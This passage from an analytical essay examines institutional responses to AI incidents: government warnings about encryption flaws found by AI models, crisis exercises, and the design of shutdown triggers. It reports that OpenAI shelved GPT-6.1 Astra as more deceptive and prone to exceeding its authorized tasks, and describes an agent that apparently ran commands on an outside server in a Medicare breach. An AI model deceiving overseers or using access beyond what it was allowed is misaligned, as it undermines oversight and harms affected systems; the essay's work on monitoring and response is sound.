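The government's message was not entirely clear. On December 2 the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while it and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both can be true, since a serious threat may be years away. But a company deciding whether to pay for an urgent replacement could have found support for either choice in these notices.

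Britain learned of the discovery from the US government. Its cybersecurity agency then confirmed that the finding was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use, according to the December 2026 report *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*. The agency saw no immediate threat either. Such a second expert opinion can help other governments accept a warning whose details they are not allowed to see.

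### The model OpenAI did not release

On September 28, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

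OpenAI needed nobody's permission to hold the model back. Internal approvals, which slow an emergency response, make it easier to stop a release.

It is less certain that OpenAI acted entirely on its own. VandeHei reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he did not name, and compared the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime". Nothing public links GPT-6.1 Astra to that scrutiny. OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to avoid another incident, since it published its apology to Australia the day the Astra news came out.

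The decision probably hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. One well-publicized refusal also can't show how strict OpenAI's standards are, because outsiders don't know how many other models came close to failing and were released.

### What crisis games can show

RAND, an American research institute, has run "Day After" exercises since the 1990s, first about nuclear weapons and later about cyberattacks. Players act as senior officials in a future crisis, then return to the present and discuss what the government should have prepared. RAND has since adapted the format to advanced AI. In a scenario called Robot Insurgency, players advise the President after deadly cyberattacks on the United States. They do not know at first whether a foreign state, a criminal group or an AI system acting by itself is responsible, and they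 spend much of their discussion on that question because the right response depends on the answer.

Officials would need to know who was responsible for an attack before they retaliated or telephoned a foreign leader, but they could protect hospitals and power companies without knowing. Hugging Face contained the July attack on its systems before it knew whose agent was responsible.

Another game, Intelligence Rising, has players lead governments and companies that are racing to build advanced AI. In a 2024 paper drawing on 43 sessions over four years, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. The finding is based on the impressions of the people who ran the sessions, and the designers had built the race into the game.

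In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 experts from agencies and companies to rehearse responding to an attack on an AI system. After a larger exercise that September, the agency published a playbook for sharing information about such incidents, which companies follow voluntarily.

A good exercise can find real weaknesses, but exercises tend to reveal gaps in the parts of a plan that their designers thought to include. Crimson Contagion, a 2019 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, found confusion among federal agencies about who was in charge, months before COVID-19 arrived. The problems it identified did not include the failure of CDC's test kit.

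Exercises are a poor guide to how long real officials would take to decide. An exercise has a timetable, which gives players a deadline that many real crises lack. It also puts people in one room who might otherwise not know whom to call, and nobody loses a job over a false alarm. These conditions should make players faster than real officials, although players also have fewer staff to consult. A delay in an exercise is therefore more informative than a quick decision.

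### How well the analogy with past crises holds

In the Medicare case, as in Katrina, a report from people with direct knowledge waited for confirmation, then passed through several bodies before it reached the top. The danger was new, which Kwon gave as one reason for OpenAI's poor response. False alarms can also be expensive, as Anthropic argued after the Commerce Department's order in June.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to the means of acting, because a company can immediately switch off a model on its own servers, but only once it knows something is wrong. The Medicare agent finished its work in about an hour, and OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out. Clearer authority to stop the agent would not have helped, but better monitoring might have.

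An hour is also too short for most committees to act. Even if approvals were due within six hours, the agent would have finished long before the deadline. The company has to decide beforehand what will trigger a shutdown of an agent that fast and which people or software may carry it out. The cryptographic weaknesses are a much slower problem because organizations will need months or years to replace the affected systems. That gives governments time to deliberate, but they could also delay too long.

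Commercial rivalry may push companies to rush where past institutions stalled. Its effect depends partly on what happens if nobody decides. Before a release, an unresolved objection can keep a model off the market, but afterwards the model keeps running while executives argue. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the joint statement by two fierce competitors show that rivalry doesn't always determine what companies do. Neither is a hard test, though, because neither company had to give up its market position.

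The largest difference may be that people never agree on how serious an AI incident was. By the Tuesday after Katrina, anyone could see that New Orleans was under water, but three months after the Medicare breach, experts still disagreed about whether it was a hack. Bot Mutiny recounts an analysis of archived versions of the site, which found that guests could send queries without a password, so the agent may have used access that the site provided. OpenAI later said that its model ran commands on the server, which suggests a hack, but neither side has released the activity logs.

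An official who waits until an AI danger is unmistakable may still be waiting when the harm is done. A company can avoid some of this delay by tying a shutdown to something an engineer can observe, such as a model running commands on an outside server. The company then doesn't have to settle whether the event was a hack before it acts.
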